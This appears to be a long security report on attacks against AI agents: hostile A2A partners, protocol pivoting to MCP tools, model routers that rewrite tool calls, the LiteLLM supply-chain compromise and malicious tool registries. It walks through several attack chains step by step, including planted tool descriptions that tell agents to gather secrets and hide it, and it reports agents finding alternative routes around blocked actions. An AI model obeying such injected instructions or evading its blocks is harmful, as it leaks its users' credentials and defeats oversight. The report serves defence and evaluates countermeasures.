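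It also rates the risk as lower with MCP, because tool servers usually handle each call separately and don't run a language model. However, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out that MCP lets a tool server ask the client's model to complete a prompt, so the server can put its own text into the model's input. A dishonest operator can also run a model behind an ordinary-looking tool.

Other researchers find fault with A2A itself. *A2ABreak* (2026) analysed the protocol's specification and found 11 vulnerabilities that remain when everyone follows the rules, according to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026). Han adds that A2A recommends but does not require separate authorization for each skill, and does not tie a task to a skill. A partner whose credential lets it send any task can therefore send any text to the agent's model, unless the operator adds restrictions.

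Unit 42 is right that session smuggling doesn't depend on a bug in A2A, but the standard could do more to limit what a hostile partner can do. If it required operators to authorize each skill separately, a supplier approved to answer requests for quotes could not use the same credential to start a software repair. The supplier could still abuse the conversation about quotes.

### A poisoned document and a partner that can reply

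Someone who hides an instruction in a document has to write it in advance, guessing which model will read it, what tools the agent has and how the user phrased the task. A hostile partner can ask the agent for these details. It can also change its wording after a refusal, or spread a suspicious request over several harmless-looking messages.

Even repeating the same attempt can help an attacker. Han found that models sometimes refused and sometimes obeyed when they received the same text. One attack succeeded against a particular combination of agent and model in 35% of runs. At that rate, if three fresh attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 73% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller within one session, because the earlier refusal would still be in the model's context.

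A hostile partner can also do useful work before it attacks. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies websites that give a coding agent real help and then exploit the trust this earns. It argues that earlier research concentrated on planted instructions and deceptive pages, and left open how honest help can lead to a harmful action. The bearing supplier could fill several orders correctly before it abuses one, and those early orders would contain no malicious text for a filter to find.

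Instructions planted in documents are still dangerous. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents across four model families followed such instructions in software documentation. An attacker can also reach thousands of agents through a document without needing a contract or account. But a hostile partner acts under its own name, so it risks losing a customer or facing a lawsuit. Authentication helps here by identifying who is to blame, provided the manufacturer notices the attack and has kept the messages.

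### How often agents obey a peer

Han ran the larger experiment with the roles reversed, so that the hostile agent sent the task and the victim received it. The attacker could authenticate and deliver messages but had no direct access to the victim's machine. It tried to persuade the victim to install a program that would stay on the machine and take commands from the attacker directly. With that program installed, the attacker could steal files without the victim's cooperation.

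Han combined three agent programs with five models from Chinese companies: Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K2.7 Code, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3. Each of the 15 pairs faced three versions of the attack, 20 times each, for a total of 900 runs. The attack succeeded in 243 runs (27%). In 50% of runs the model avoided the malicious part entirely, in 14% it started on it but stopped, and in 9% it obeyed but the agent program blocked it.

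| Agent program | What it told the model about the peer's message | Model avoided the malicious part | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | The sender is untrusted | 69% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | The message arrived over A2A | 35% | 24% |
| Claude Code | Nothing | 46% | 45% |

The last row covers Anthropic's agent program running other companies' models, so it is not a result about Claude. OpenClaw's models resisted less often than Claude Code's, but fewer attacks succeeded, partly because OpenClaw blocked some actions that its model had agreed to take. In one case, the model obeyed in every run and OpenClaw stopped every attack. These blocks have to cover every route to the same result, because the models often looked for another way to do what the attacker wanted, such as by writing a file through the command line when the usual tool was blocked.

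To isolate the effect of Hermes's warning, Han replaced it with a more neutral description for one attack on one model, and the success rate rose from 0% to 60%. This is strong evidence that the warning matters, but the average effect is probably smaller, because Han chose the attack and model on which the three agent programs had differed most. The 60% figure also comes from 20 runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 39% to 78%.

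The 27% figure does not describe agents in general, because Han designed the attacks to produce varied outcomes rather than the highest success rate, and left out the leading US models. None of the three programs restricted which tasks a partner's credential could start.

The experiment also doesn't show whether agents obey peers more readily than users or documents, because Han didn't test the same request from a user or in a document. Han tested two other sources on Hermes. A malicious tool that was already installed succeeded in 95% of runs without a warning label, and a stored memory of an earlier successful attack raised the success rate of a new one from 0 to 35%. After Han labelled each source as untrusted, the models refused every time. But the tool test started at a later stage of the attack, so its rate can't be ranked against the peer's 60%. A fair comparison would keep the request's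 wording the same and change only its source.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a related weakness, whether models act on text that falsely claims authority. In 7,500 trials with 15 models under a restrictive policy, they did so 1.76% of the time. But certain fixed attacks worked 40 to 100% of the time on particular models, and the rates changed between testing periods. The average therefore understates the risk to a company that runs one of these models, especially if its partner has time to find an attack that works.

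### Protocol pivoting

The manufacturer's purchasing agent deals with suppliers over A2A and with the manufacturer's own systems over MCP. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a restaurant's agent orders ingredients from supplier agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's inventory over MCP. A partner that can influence such an agent over A2A may be able to reach the systems the agent uses over MCP.

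Anas Mohiuddin Syed, who develops a security scanner for tool servers, calls this *protocol pivoting*. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) presents it as a new class of attack. The attacker gains a foothold through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and ends up with abilities that only another protocol offers. In one of the preprint's three scenarios, a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A and gains capabilities that belong to MCP. Applied to the purchasing example, that could work as follows:

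1. The attacker's agent contacts the purchasing agent over A2A as a known supplier. A hostile supplier can skip the impersonation and use its own name.
2. It says it needs the manufacturer's stock history to plan deliveries.
3. The purchasing agent calls the stock tool over MCP with its own token.
4. The tool server accepts the token and queries the stock database with credentials of its own.
5. The purchasing agent sends the result back over A2A.

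The supplier never connects to the tool server and has no permission there. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that systems behind a tool server, such as the database, authorize requests by the server's identity alone and cannot determine which agent started a request or why. Kim and colleagues, whose work Han summarises, showed that an outside agent can steer an internal MCP tool into sensitive operations without violating either protocol.

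A later draft by Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes a chain in the opposite direction. A hidden instruction leads an agent to call a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity. The draft does not test this chain. It also wrongly says that MCP has no binding security requirements. MCP requires any tool server that supports authorization to check each token's audience.

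It is debatable whether this is a new class of attack. Before Syed's preprint, Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* had described attacks that spread between agents as "a variant of prompt injection". In those attacks, too, agents act as confused deputies that pass on malicious data. Syed's draft gives the sceptics some support, because its attack chain starts with an injected instruction and it uses the milder term "lateral-movement pattern". Lateral movement is a long-established term for an intruder moving from one system to another. The ADK attack made the same kind of jump through a GitHub comment, without A2A or MCP.

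Schneider (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI agents as attack pivots* that agents create a new form of lateral movement, because they connect separate systems without a new network path or a stolen password. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats the point where one protocol's messages become another's as a security boundary that existing frameworks do not examine. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) listed "Cross-Protocol Confusion" as a separate threat in April, a month before Syed's preprint. That earlier listing supports treating the boundary separately but weakens the claim that the preprint's finding is new.

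The sceptics have the better argument about how the attack works. In the stock-records example, the purchasing agent's model follows text that it should have treated as a stranger's request, which is prompt injection. The change of protocol still matters in practice, because the manufacturer's software can identify the supplier on the A2A side, while the tool server on the MCP side can identify only the purchasing agent. The tool server therefore can't enforce a rule against showing stock records to suppliers unless something passes it the supplier's identity. A program that translated permissions wrongly between the two protocols could cause a similar leak without a model reading any text, and that would not be prompt injection.

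### Testing the proposed defences

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence, provided the request goes through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a fixed part of the application's screen or a notification on the user's phone. An approval request that named the share and the quantity would probably have stopped the unauthorized trade. The ServiceNow attack shows why the channel matters, because the agent in that case asked the impostor to confirm.

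The approval also has to cover one specific action. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that MCP had no way to limit a user's consent to particular details of a tool call, or to withdraw it later. An application that saves a "yes" for the trading tool might let the next purchase through without asking. A user may also approve an action that their permission doesn't cover. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives the example of an outside description containing an instruction to send a secret to an attacker. Even if the user accepts the dialog, permission to use a calendar doesn't cover sending the secret to that destination. The program that carries out the action therefore needs to check that the permission covers it, as well as that the user approved it.

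Approval does much less against the first demonstration, in which the financial assistant only answered questions. The research assistant was an approved destination, and the secrets travelled in ordinary messages. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports the same limit for permissions on individual calls, which cannot detect sensitive content sent to an authorized recipient. For approval to help, the user would have to approve every reply, and few people would read 17 log entries to get a news briefing. Unit 42 also suggests showing users the agent's activity as it happens, but this too depends on users being willing to read it.

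Its second proposal, *context grounding*, has the client record the user's original request and compare each message from the remote agent with it. If the conversation drifts too far from the request, the client ends the session. A question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to recognise as a departure than an order to buy shares during a request for news, because a good analyst might ask the same question to make the briefing more relevant.

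In the purchasing example, the supplier might ask for the manufacturer's budget so it can recommend a suitable grade of bearing. The question is on topic, but a truthful answer would let the supplier quote €39,500 for bearings it would have sold for €31,000. The buyer might then approve the purchase on a separate device, since the price is within the limit and the order is what they asked for.

Unit 42 reports no test of context grounding, so its error rate is unknown. If a language model makes the comparison, it also has to read the attacker's text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* found that rewording and adaptive attacks could defeat the prompt-based defences it tested. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a model screened the contents of web pages but missed a malicious instruction in a page's address. Trail of Bits recommends putting checks in the software that coordinates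 the agents, where the agents cannot switch them off or misreport the results.

Signed agent cards, the third proposal, would not have stopped either demonstration, because the research assistant's operator could have signed an accurate card. Unit 42 acknowledges that signing does not prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. A card's signature also covers only the card, so it does not provide the tamper-evident record of all interactions that Unit 42 attributes to verifiable credentials. To prove later what the supplier's agent asked, the manufacturer would need signed messages or a reliable log of its own.

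A simpler precaution in the first demonstration would have been to request the news briefing through a separate agent with an empty context and no trading tool. The financial assistant had retrieved the portfolio before it asked for the news, so the portfolio was in the conversation when the questions began. The separate agent would have had no investments to reveal. Trail of Bits recommends a similar separation, in which a system with access to untrusted data cannot send information out.

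A negotiating agent needs more information, because it has to determine whether a price is acceptable. The manufacturer could keep the budget in an ordinary program that returns only yes or no for each quote. But a supplier that learned each answer could still find the limit by trial and error. If the supplier started with a range of €0 to €80,000, ten well-chosen quotes would narrow it to about €80. The program would therefore also have to cap the number of quotes each supplier can submit.

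## Compromised gateways: model routers and LiteLLM

A hostile supplier sees only what the purchasing agent sends it, but the operator of a gateway between the agent and its language model sees everything the model reads, including the budget and rival bids, and can change the model's instructions to the agent. Attackers set up some gateways themselves and break into others run by honest operators. Choosing an operator carefully protects a customer against dishonest operators, but much less against break-ins.

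### Why a router can rewrite a tool call

A *model router* is a gateway that forwards an agent's language model requests to one of several providers and returns the replies. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage keys, reduce costs and switch models when one fails. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, adds that routers are especially common where direct access to a provider is restricted or expensive.

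Suppose the purchasing agent reaches its model through a router:

1. The manufacturer's developers enter the router's address in the agent's settings, where the model provider's address would normally go.
2. The agent opens a TLS connection to the router and sends the conversation so far. The router decrypts it.
3. The router opens a separate TLS connection to the model provider and forwards the request.
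4. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool and the values to give it. This one pays €31,000 into the bearing supplier's account. The router decrypts the reply.
5. The router encrypts the reply again and sends it to the agent, whose program makes the payment.

Between steps 4 and 5, the router can replace the account number without failing any check on either connection. The agent has verified the certificate of the router its developers chose, and the provider has verified the router's key. Mutual TLS would not detect the change either, because the router holds a genuine private key for each connection. The payment server then receives a well-formed request from the real purchasing agent, with a valid token for the right audience.

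Routers can also buy their access from other routers. Crosley repeats an example in which a request passes through a reseller, then a company that pools keys, then a well-known routing service, before it reaches the company that runs the model. Every party on the way can read and alter the traffic, but the customer has chosen only the reseller and cannot see the rest.

### What 428 routers did with test traffic

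In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated test environment. The agent carried out every tool call the router returned while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.

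The traffic also contained planted credentials. Some were keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and nobody else had a legitimate reason to use those keys. Another was the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to an attacker's command or software package | 1 | 8 |
| Hid such changes until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
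| Someone used a planted AWS key after it crossed the router | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers that hid their changes began making them only after 50 requests. The other made changes only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval on a Rust or Go programming project. A customer who tested either router with a few simple requests would have found nothing wrong. The wallet held less than $50, so the thief was evidently willing to steal small sums.

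These figures are weak evidence about the gateways that large companies use. Crosley reports that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that most of the free ones ran one of two open-source templates, and that the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The study also can't show whether paying for a router makes it safer. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

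The counts may also be too low for the routers in the sample. The tests would have missed any router that misbehaves only under conditions they did not meet, or one that copied a secret without using it. The 17 AWS keys were clearly stolen, but in each case the thief could have been further along the chain than the router being tested.

Two further experiments tested what happens along that chain. In one, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The traffic also exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Crosley notes that the researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

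For the other, they set up weakly secured decoy routers, which other people then built into working services. The decoys received the traffic of 440 Codex sessions, including 99 credentials. The people running those sessions had probably never heard of the decoys. In 401 of the sessions, the agent could run commands without asking anyone, so a dishonest operator would not have had to time an attack carefully.

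### A signature from the model provider

The agent could detect a changed account number if it had evidence of what the model originally produced. Liu and colleagues propose that the model provider sign each reply, much as a company's mail server can sign outgoing email. In the purchasing example, this would work as follows:

1. The agent's software adds a single-use nonce to its request.
2. The model produces the payment call. The provider's server puts the model's name, the tool's name, the amount, an account number ending in 4417, the reason the model stopped and the nonce into canonical form, and signs the result with the provider's private key.
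3. The router changes the account number to one ending in 9082 and passes the signature on.
4. The agent's software rebuilds the canonical form from the reply it received. It checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the developers obtained directly from the provider.
5. The check fails, because the provider signed 4417 and the reply contains 9082. The software refuses to make the payment.

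As with agent cards, the software must also reject unsigned replies. The nonce stops the router from reusing a signed payment from an earlier conversation. The signature covers the model's name, so it would also expose a router that charges for an expensive model but supplies a cheap one.

The signed fields in this proposal do not include the request to the model, so the router could change the account number in the supplier's invoice before the model reads it. The model would then ask for a payment to the wrong account, and the provider would correctly sign that payment request.

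*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap by signing traffic in both directions. A small program beside the agent signs each request, and a gateway in front of the model signs the fields the model produces. Only these two programs hold private keys. The system can also encrypt the messages, leaving only details needed for routing, such as the model's name, readable. Encryption protects secrets from the router. Signatures alone cannot, because the router has already read the secrets by the time the provider signs anything.

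A trustworthy party, most naturally the provider, still has to run the gateway at the model's end. Routers that translate between providers' formats would also have to change, because the recipient can't check a translated reply against the signature unless the router includes the original.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead puts the router inside protected hardware, which can prove to a customer which program it is running. The design blocked all four router attacks its developers tested. It suits an honest operator who wants to prove that nobody can tamper with the traffic, but a dishonest reseller has no reason to adopt it.

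Even a complete signature proves only that the payment request came from the model, which someone may have misled. When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed tool calls, and MCP did not support signing them either.

### Defences that need no help from the provider

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and tested it with four agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply had been changed in transit. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and altered package names did so in 99.6% of cases. Crosley points out that these figures measure only delivery, and that a permission prompt might still have stopped the action.

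*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested whether tampering changes what coding agents do. Vaughan (2026), in *Router-Side Injection*, reports that the baseline defences of four coding agents had a success rate of 0% at all four levels of attack, so it is unwise to rely on an agent's default settings to catch an altered call.

An operator can add defences of its own. Liu and colleagues tested three, and Crosley gives the results:

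| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package name | Attack that waits for a condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Tamper-evident log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The *policy gate* checks each command just before it runs. It allows only downloads from listed websites and installations of listed packages. It did best in the main test, but an attacker who knew about it got past it every time, either by putting the malicious file on a permitted website or by planting a script for a harmless-looking command to run later. The package list matters as much as the website list, because a swapped package usually comes from the same trusted site as the real one.

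*Anomaly screening* scores how suspicious each tool call looks. At its 6.7% false-alarm rate, an agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 67 false alarms daily. With false alarms limited to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

The log helps an investigator work out which sessions went through a bad router, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry is about 1.26 kilobytes, which is small enough for almost anyone to keep a log.

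All these rates come from artificial test data the researchers generated, so they are a better guide to how the defences compare than to how each would perform in daily use. The gate covers commands and packages but not payments, so to protect the purchasing agent, the manufacturer could keep a list of approved supplier accounts in the payment server. The server would then reject the account ending in 9082, no matter who had changed the number.

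### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI that gives programs a single interface for calling more than 100 model providers. Developers can build it into their own software or run it as a server for a whole company. The organisations that rely on it usually run it themselves, so they have no motive to alter their own traffic. In 2026, attackers targeted both the published software and the servers that ran it.

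The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used a service account to publish a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy for every new release and accepted new versions of Trivy automatically.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identify two more weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. They believe the poisoned Trivy read those passwords and sent them to the attackers.

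On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. PyPI accepted them because the publishing credentials were valid. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway server, while version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, including during the installation itself.

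The code collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Crosley says Liu and colleagues cite this incident as an example of large-scale tool-call rewriting. The incident did put the attackers in a position to rewrite tool calls, but the code that LiteLLM and FutureSearch describe stole secrets and tried to spread.

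FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug exposed the malware in LiteLLM. A plugin on an engineer's computer installed LiteLLM without the engineer asking for it, and the bug caused the malware to keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed.

PyPI blocked both versions at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the period as about 40 minutes, but advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying an exact version to check, because the last copies stayed up until then. The attack did not affect the official ready-made server image or LiteLLM's own cloud service. The stolen secrets remained usable until their owners replaced them.

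PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which accepts uploads only from a particular build process, might not have prevented the attack, although FutureSearch argues that it would have. The feature would have made a stolen password useless, but the attackers already had code running in LiteLLM's shared build environment and might have published from there. LiteLLM's plan is stronger because it combines short-lived credentials with a separate environment for each stage.

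### How many organisations lost secrets

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions. It also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted one of them. Not every download represents a victim, and a participant in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* warned that automatic copies of PyPI inflate such counts.

Copies probably explain only a small part of this total, because two ordinary installation tools, pip and uv, accounted for 32,043 of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8. But one company's build system can install the same package many times in 46 minutes, so there must be far fewer organisations than downloads.

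In August, the security company CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets may have leaked, based on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. CloudSEK's page calls the files "pipelines", but The Hacker News (2026) and the security company SOCRadar describe them as files. Infostealers (2026) analysed the raw data separately and linked 118,829 automated build runs to nearly 2,500 organisations, which supports CloudSEK's count of organisations but not its count of pipelines.

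SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, so LiteLLM was not the source of most of this exposure. The collection had been running for five days by then, which matches the timing of the poisoned Trivy release. By this measure, only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations were first exposed on 24 March or later, although some of the others may have lost more secrets through LiteLLM.

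CloudSEK says that even a strong match does not prove a successful break-in, and The Hacker News stresses that the totals are not a count of victims. The evidence supports a large theft of secrets across the whole campaign, but the share due to LiteLLM is unknown and probably much smaller. The data remained a danger, since SOCRadar found people offering it on Telegram in connection with a ransomware scheme.

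### Attacks on running gateways

The March attackers did not need a flaw in LiteLLM's own code, but in April its maintainers disclosed one in the step that checks a caller's key. According to SecurityWeek, the server inserted the caller's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could send a command in place of a key. The query ran before the server had decided whether to let the caller in, so anyone who could reach the server could try this without an account.

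Clark's report for Sysdig, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), describes an attack within 36 hours of the flaw's publication. Monthly gateway updates would have been far too slow to protect against it. The attack targeted the tables containing customers' keys, model providers' credentials and the server's settings, but the report does not show how many gateways lost their keys.

Another flaw turned the gateway into a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Crosley describes how any user with a valid key could give LiteLLM a different destination for a model request, and the gateway would then send its own provider key to that address. LiteLLM had tried to block dangerous settings using a list of names, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside others.

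LiteLLM released fixes for this flaw in August. Attackers had already tried similar methods on another feature, which tests whether a model connection works. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that most of these attempts avoided the part that an earlier fix protected. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends version 1.84.0 or later, but Crosley's account lists that version among those affected by the flaw fixed in August.

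Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) shows what an intruder could do besides stealing keys. Its researchers combined three flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the server. They reported these in February, and LiteLLM had fixed all three by 25 April. In the demonstration, a developer used Claude Code through the gateway in a mode where a second model, rather than a person, approves each action:

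1. The developer types a greeting.
2. The intruder's code on the gateway replaces the model's reply with a tool call that runs a command on the developer's computer.
3. Claude Code asks the second model whether the command is safe.
4. That request goes through the same gateway. The intruder's code changes its context so that the command appears to be allowed.
5. Claude Code runs the command, which gives the intruder control of the computer.
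6. The code removes traces of the false tool call from the next request to the model.

An instruction hidden in a web page works only if the model follows it. Here the model made no mistake, so training it to resist such instructions would not have helped. The safety check failed because it relied on the same compromised gateway as the command it was checking. A fixed rule on the developer's computer, such as Liu and colleagues' policy gate, would not have depended on the gateway.

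### Whether to keep the keys in one place

Trend Micro concludes that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI, but that gateways such as LiteLLM were valuable to the attackers because they hold so many keys. This is a good reason to protect gateways carefully, but not necessarily to avoid them, since a company without one still has to keep its keys somewhere.

Suppose the manufacturer runs 200 agents on separate machines and has accounts with five model providers. Without a gateway, each machine might hold the same five keys. A thief could steal all five from any one machine, and the manufacturer would then have to replace them on all 200.

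With a gateway, each agent needs just a *virtual key*, which works only at that gateway. If someone steals one, the manufacturer can cancel it without disturbing the other 199 agents. The manufacturer can also set every agent's spending limits and permitted models in one place, and check a single log to see which agent made each request. Malware like that in LiteLLM would have found much less of value on a machine that held only a virtual key for a private gateway.

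However, someone who takes over the gateway gets the five provider keys and can read and change the traffic of all 200 agents. Obsidian Security notes that if the gateway also connects agents to tools, the intruder may get OAuth tokens and passwords for internal systems. The worst case for the provider keys alone is no worse than before. The added danger comes from access to the traffic and the tool credentials, so the manufacturer should think hard before routing payments through the same gateway as model requests.

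An intruder who controls the gateway can also switch off the central rules and may be able to alter the central log. The manufacturer can reduce these risks by sending log entries to a separate system that the gateway cannot edit, and by enforcing the most important limits at the payment server.

A gateway is probably worth these risks for a company with many agents if the company keeps it off the public internet and can install urgent fixes within hours. The case for using an unknown reseller is much weaker, because the reseller controls the rules, logs and provider keys, leaving the customer with the risks of a central gateway but few of its benefits. A reputable outside operator offers a contract and someone to hold responsible, but a single break-in could affect all its customers, as happened when attackers stole customers' tokens from the integrator Salesloft Drift.

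Signed tool calls would improve this trade-off, since the gateway could still read traffic and block requests but could no longer change a reply unnoticed. Encrypting the messages too would protect secrets from an intruder, but the gateway could then not check whether an agent was about to send the rival bids to a supplier. The manufacturer would have to move that check to the agents' own machines and maintain it on all 200.

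## Compromised registries: directories of tools and agents

A registry influences which programs an agent connects to but, unlike a gateway, usually carries none of the traffic between them. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs freight quotes and finds a tool server for them in a public registry. If the registry also runs that server, a break-in at the registry exposes everything the agent sends to the server. If someone else runs the server, they can change it after the manufacturer has approved it. A platform that issues keys to its member agents can also leak those keys, which lets outsiders pose as the members.

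### Smithery: from a build file to other customers' servers

Smithery is a registry of MCP tool servers that also hosts many of them. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery turns the code into a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. The developer writes the instructions for this build, so Smithery's build machine runs commands written by strangers. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found a way from those instructions to other customers' servers:

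1. The attacker submits a tool server with a configuration file that names the folder the build may read. The attacker names a folder outside the repository.
2. Smithery does not check the location. The build machine copies the whole folder into the attacker's build, and this folder turns out to be the home folder of the account that runs all the builds.
3. The attacker's build instructions send a list of the copied files to an outside website. The list includes a file of saved Docker logins.
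4. A second build sends out the contents of that file, which include a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery runs its servers.
5. The build machine needs this token only to store finished images, but the token also gives control over Smithery's machines at Fly.io. The attacker can now run commands on them.

The token gave access to 3,243 applications, mostly hosted tool servers but also parts of Smithery's own systems. GitGuardian ran a harmless command with administrator rights on one machine. It then recorded a hosted server's incoming traffic and found a client's key for the Brave search service. It did not repeat this on the other servers, but the token's permissions covered them too.

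If the freight server had been one of these servers, the purchasing agent's connection checks would still have passed, as with a compromised gateway. An intruder there could have copied the manufacturer's key, returned false quotes, or hidden instructions in the quotes. GitGuardian notes that most tool servers use long-lived keys instead of OAuth, so a stolen key could have worked for months.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

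*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker found a flaw in the tool server of Mittwald, a German web host. The server lets customers manage their hosting accounts through AI assistants. The attacker read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald's server was not part of a registry, but the case shows that attackers look for customers' credentials on hosted tool servers.

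### postmark-mcp: one added line

A well-run registry can still list a program whose developer later makes it malicious. Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an official tool server that lets agents send email. In September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak published a copy of it, called postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The copy worked normally until version 1.0.16, in which the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the change.

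No authentication check could have detected this. The user had installed the package and wanted the agent to send the email, and the tool had permission to send it. The agent received the usual confirmation each time.

Koi presents the package as a trusted tool that turned malicious after fifteen good versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had only two days to earn users' trust, and its copied name probably did more to attract them than its record did.

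The scale of the theft is also unclear. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads, which would include any copies of the earlier, harmless versions. Users of the malicious version probably had email stolen, but Koi guessed the volume without counting stolen messages.

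The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This prevented new installations but left existing copies running.

### Deadbugz: a change after three calls

A tool server can also become malicious without a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security discovered in August 2026. The attacker's server, called productivity-suite, offered one tool to format text and another to summarise it. After a client had made three tool calls, the server changed the tool descriptions it sent to that client. The new descriptions contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user.

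MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, so the client can fetch the new descriptions and pass them to the model. This is useful when a developer adds a feature, but *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. A user who had approved a text formatter would get no warning if it later became a different tool.

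The campaign relied mainly on GitHub rather than registries. One account opened 23 pull requests to unrelated projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server's address to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden program on the user's computer, and only two were requests for a directory listing. When Pillar Security checked, maintainers had merged none of them. The company confirmed that the mechanism worked by triggering the changed descriptions on the live server with harmless requests, but reported no victims.

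### Why review at installation misses these changes

A reviewer who read the code of postmark-mcp on 16 September would have found nothing wrong, because the developer had not yet written the malicious line. Deadbugz contained its malicious text from the start, but a reviewer who tried each tool once would have stopped one call before the text appeared.

Reading productivity-suite's public source code would have revealed the counter, but this check is not reliable for remote servers. OX Security points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that a remote server can run code that differs from its public repository.

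An entry can also become dangerous after its developer abandons it. OX Security examined 15,465 listings across five registries and found six host names on expired domains, which anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from any agent that still used the old address. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found a similar problem with GitHub accounts. Four registries listed 1,379 dead links, and an attacker could re-register some of the owners' account names and recreate the missing tool servers.

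However, changes are common, and most are innocent. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had undergone what the study calls a silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers. In a change closer to a takeover, the remote address of 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of those developers may only have switched hosting companies, but the registry's records cannot show whether they did.

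Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is a weak reason to distrust them, because the findings came from a pattern scanner, and only 56% of the scanner's alarms were correct in a sample that Kraishan checked by hand.

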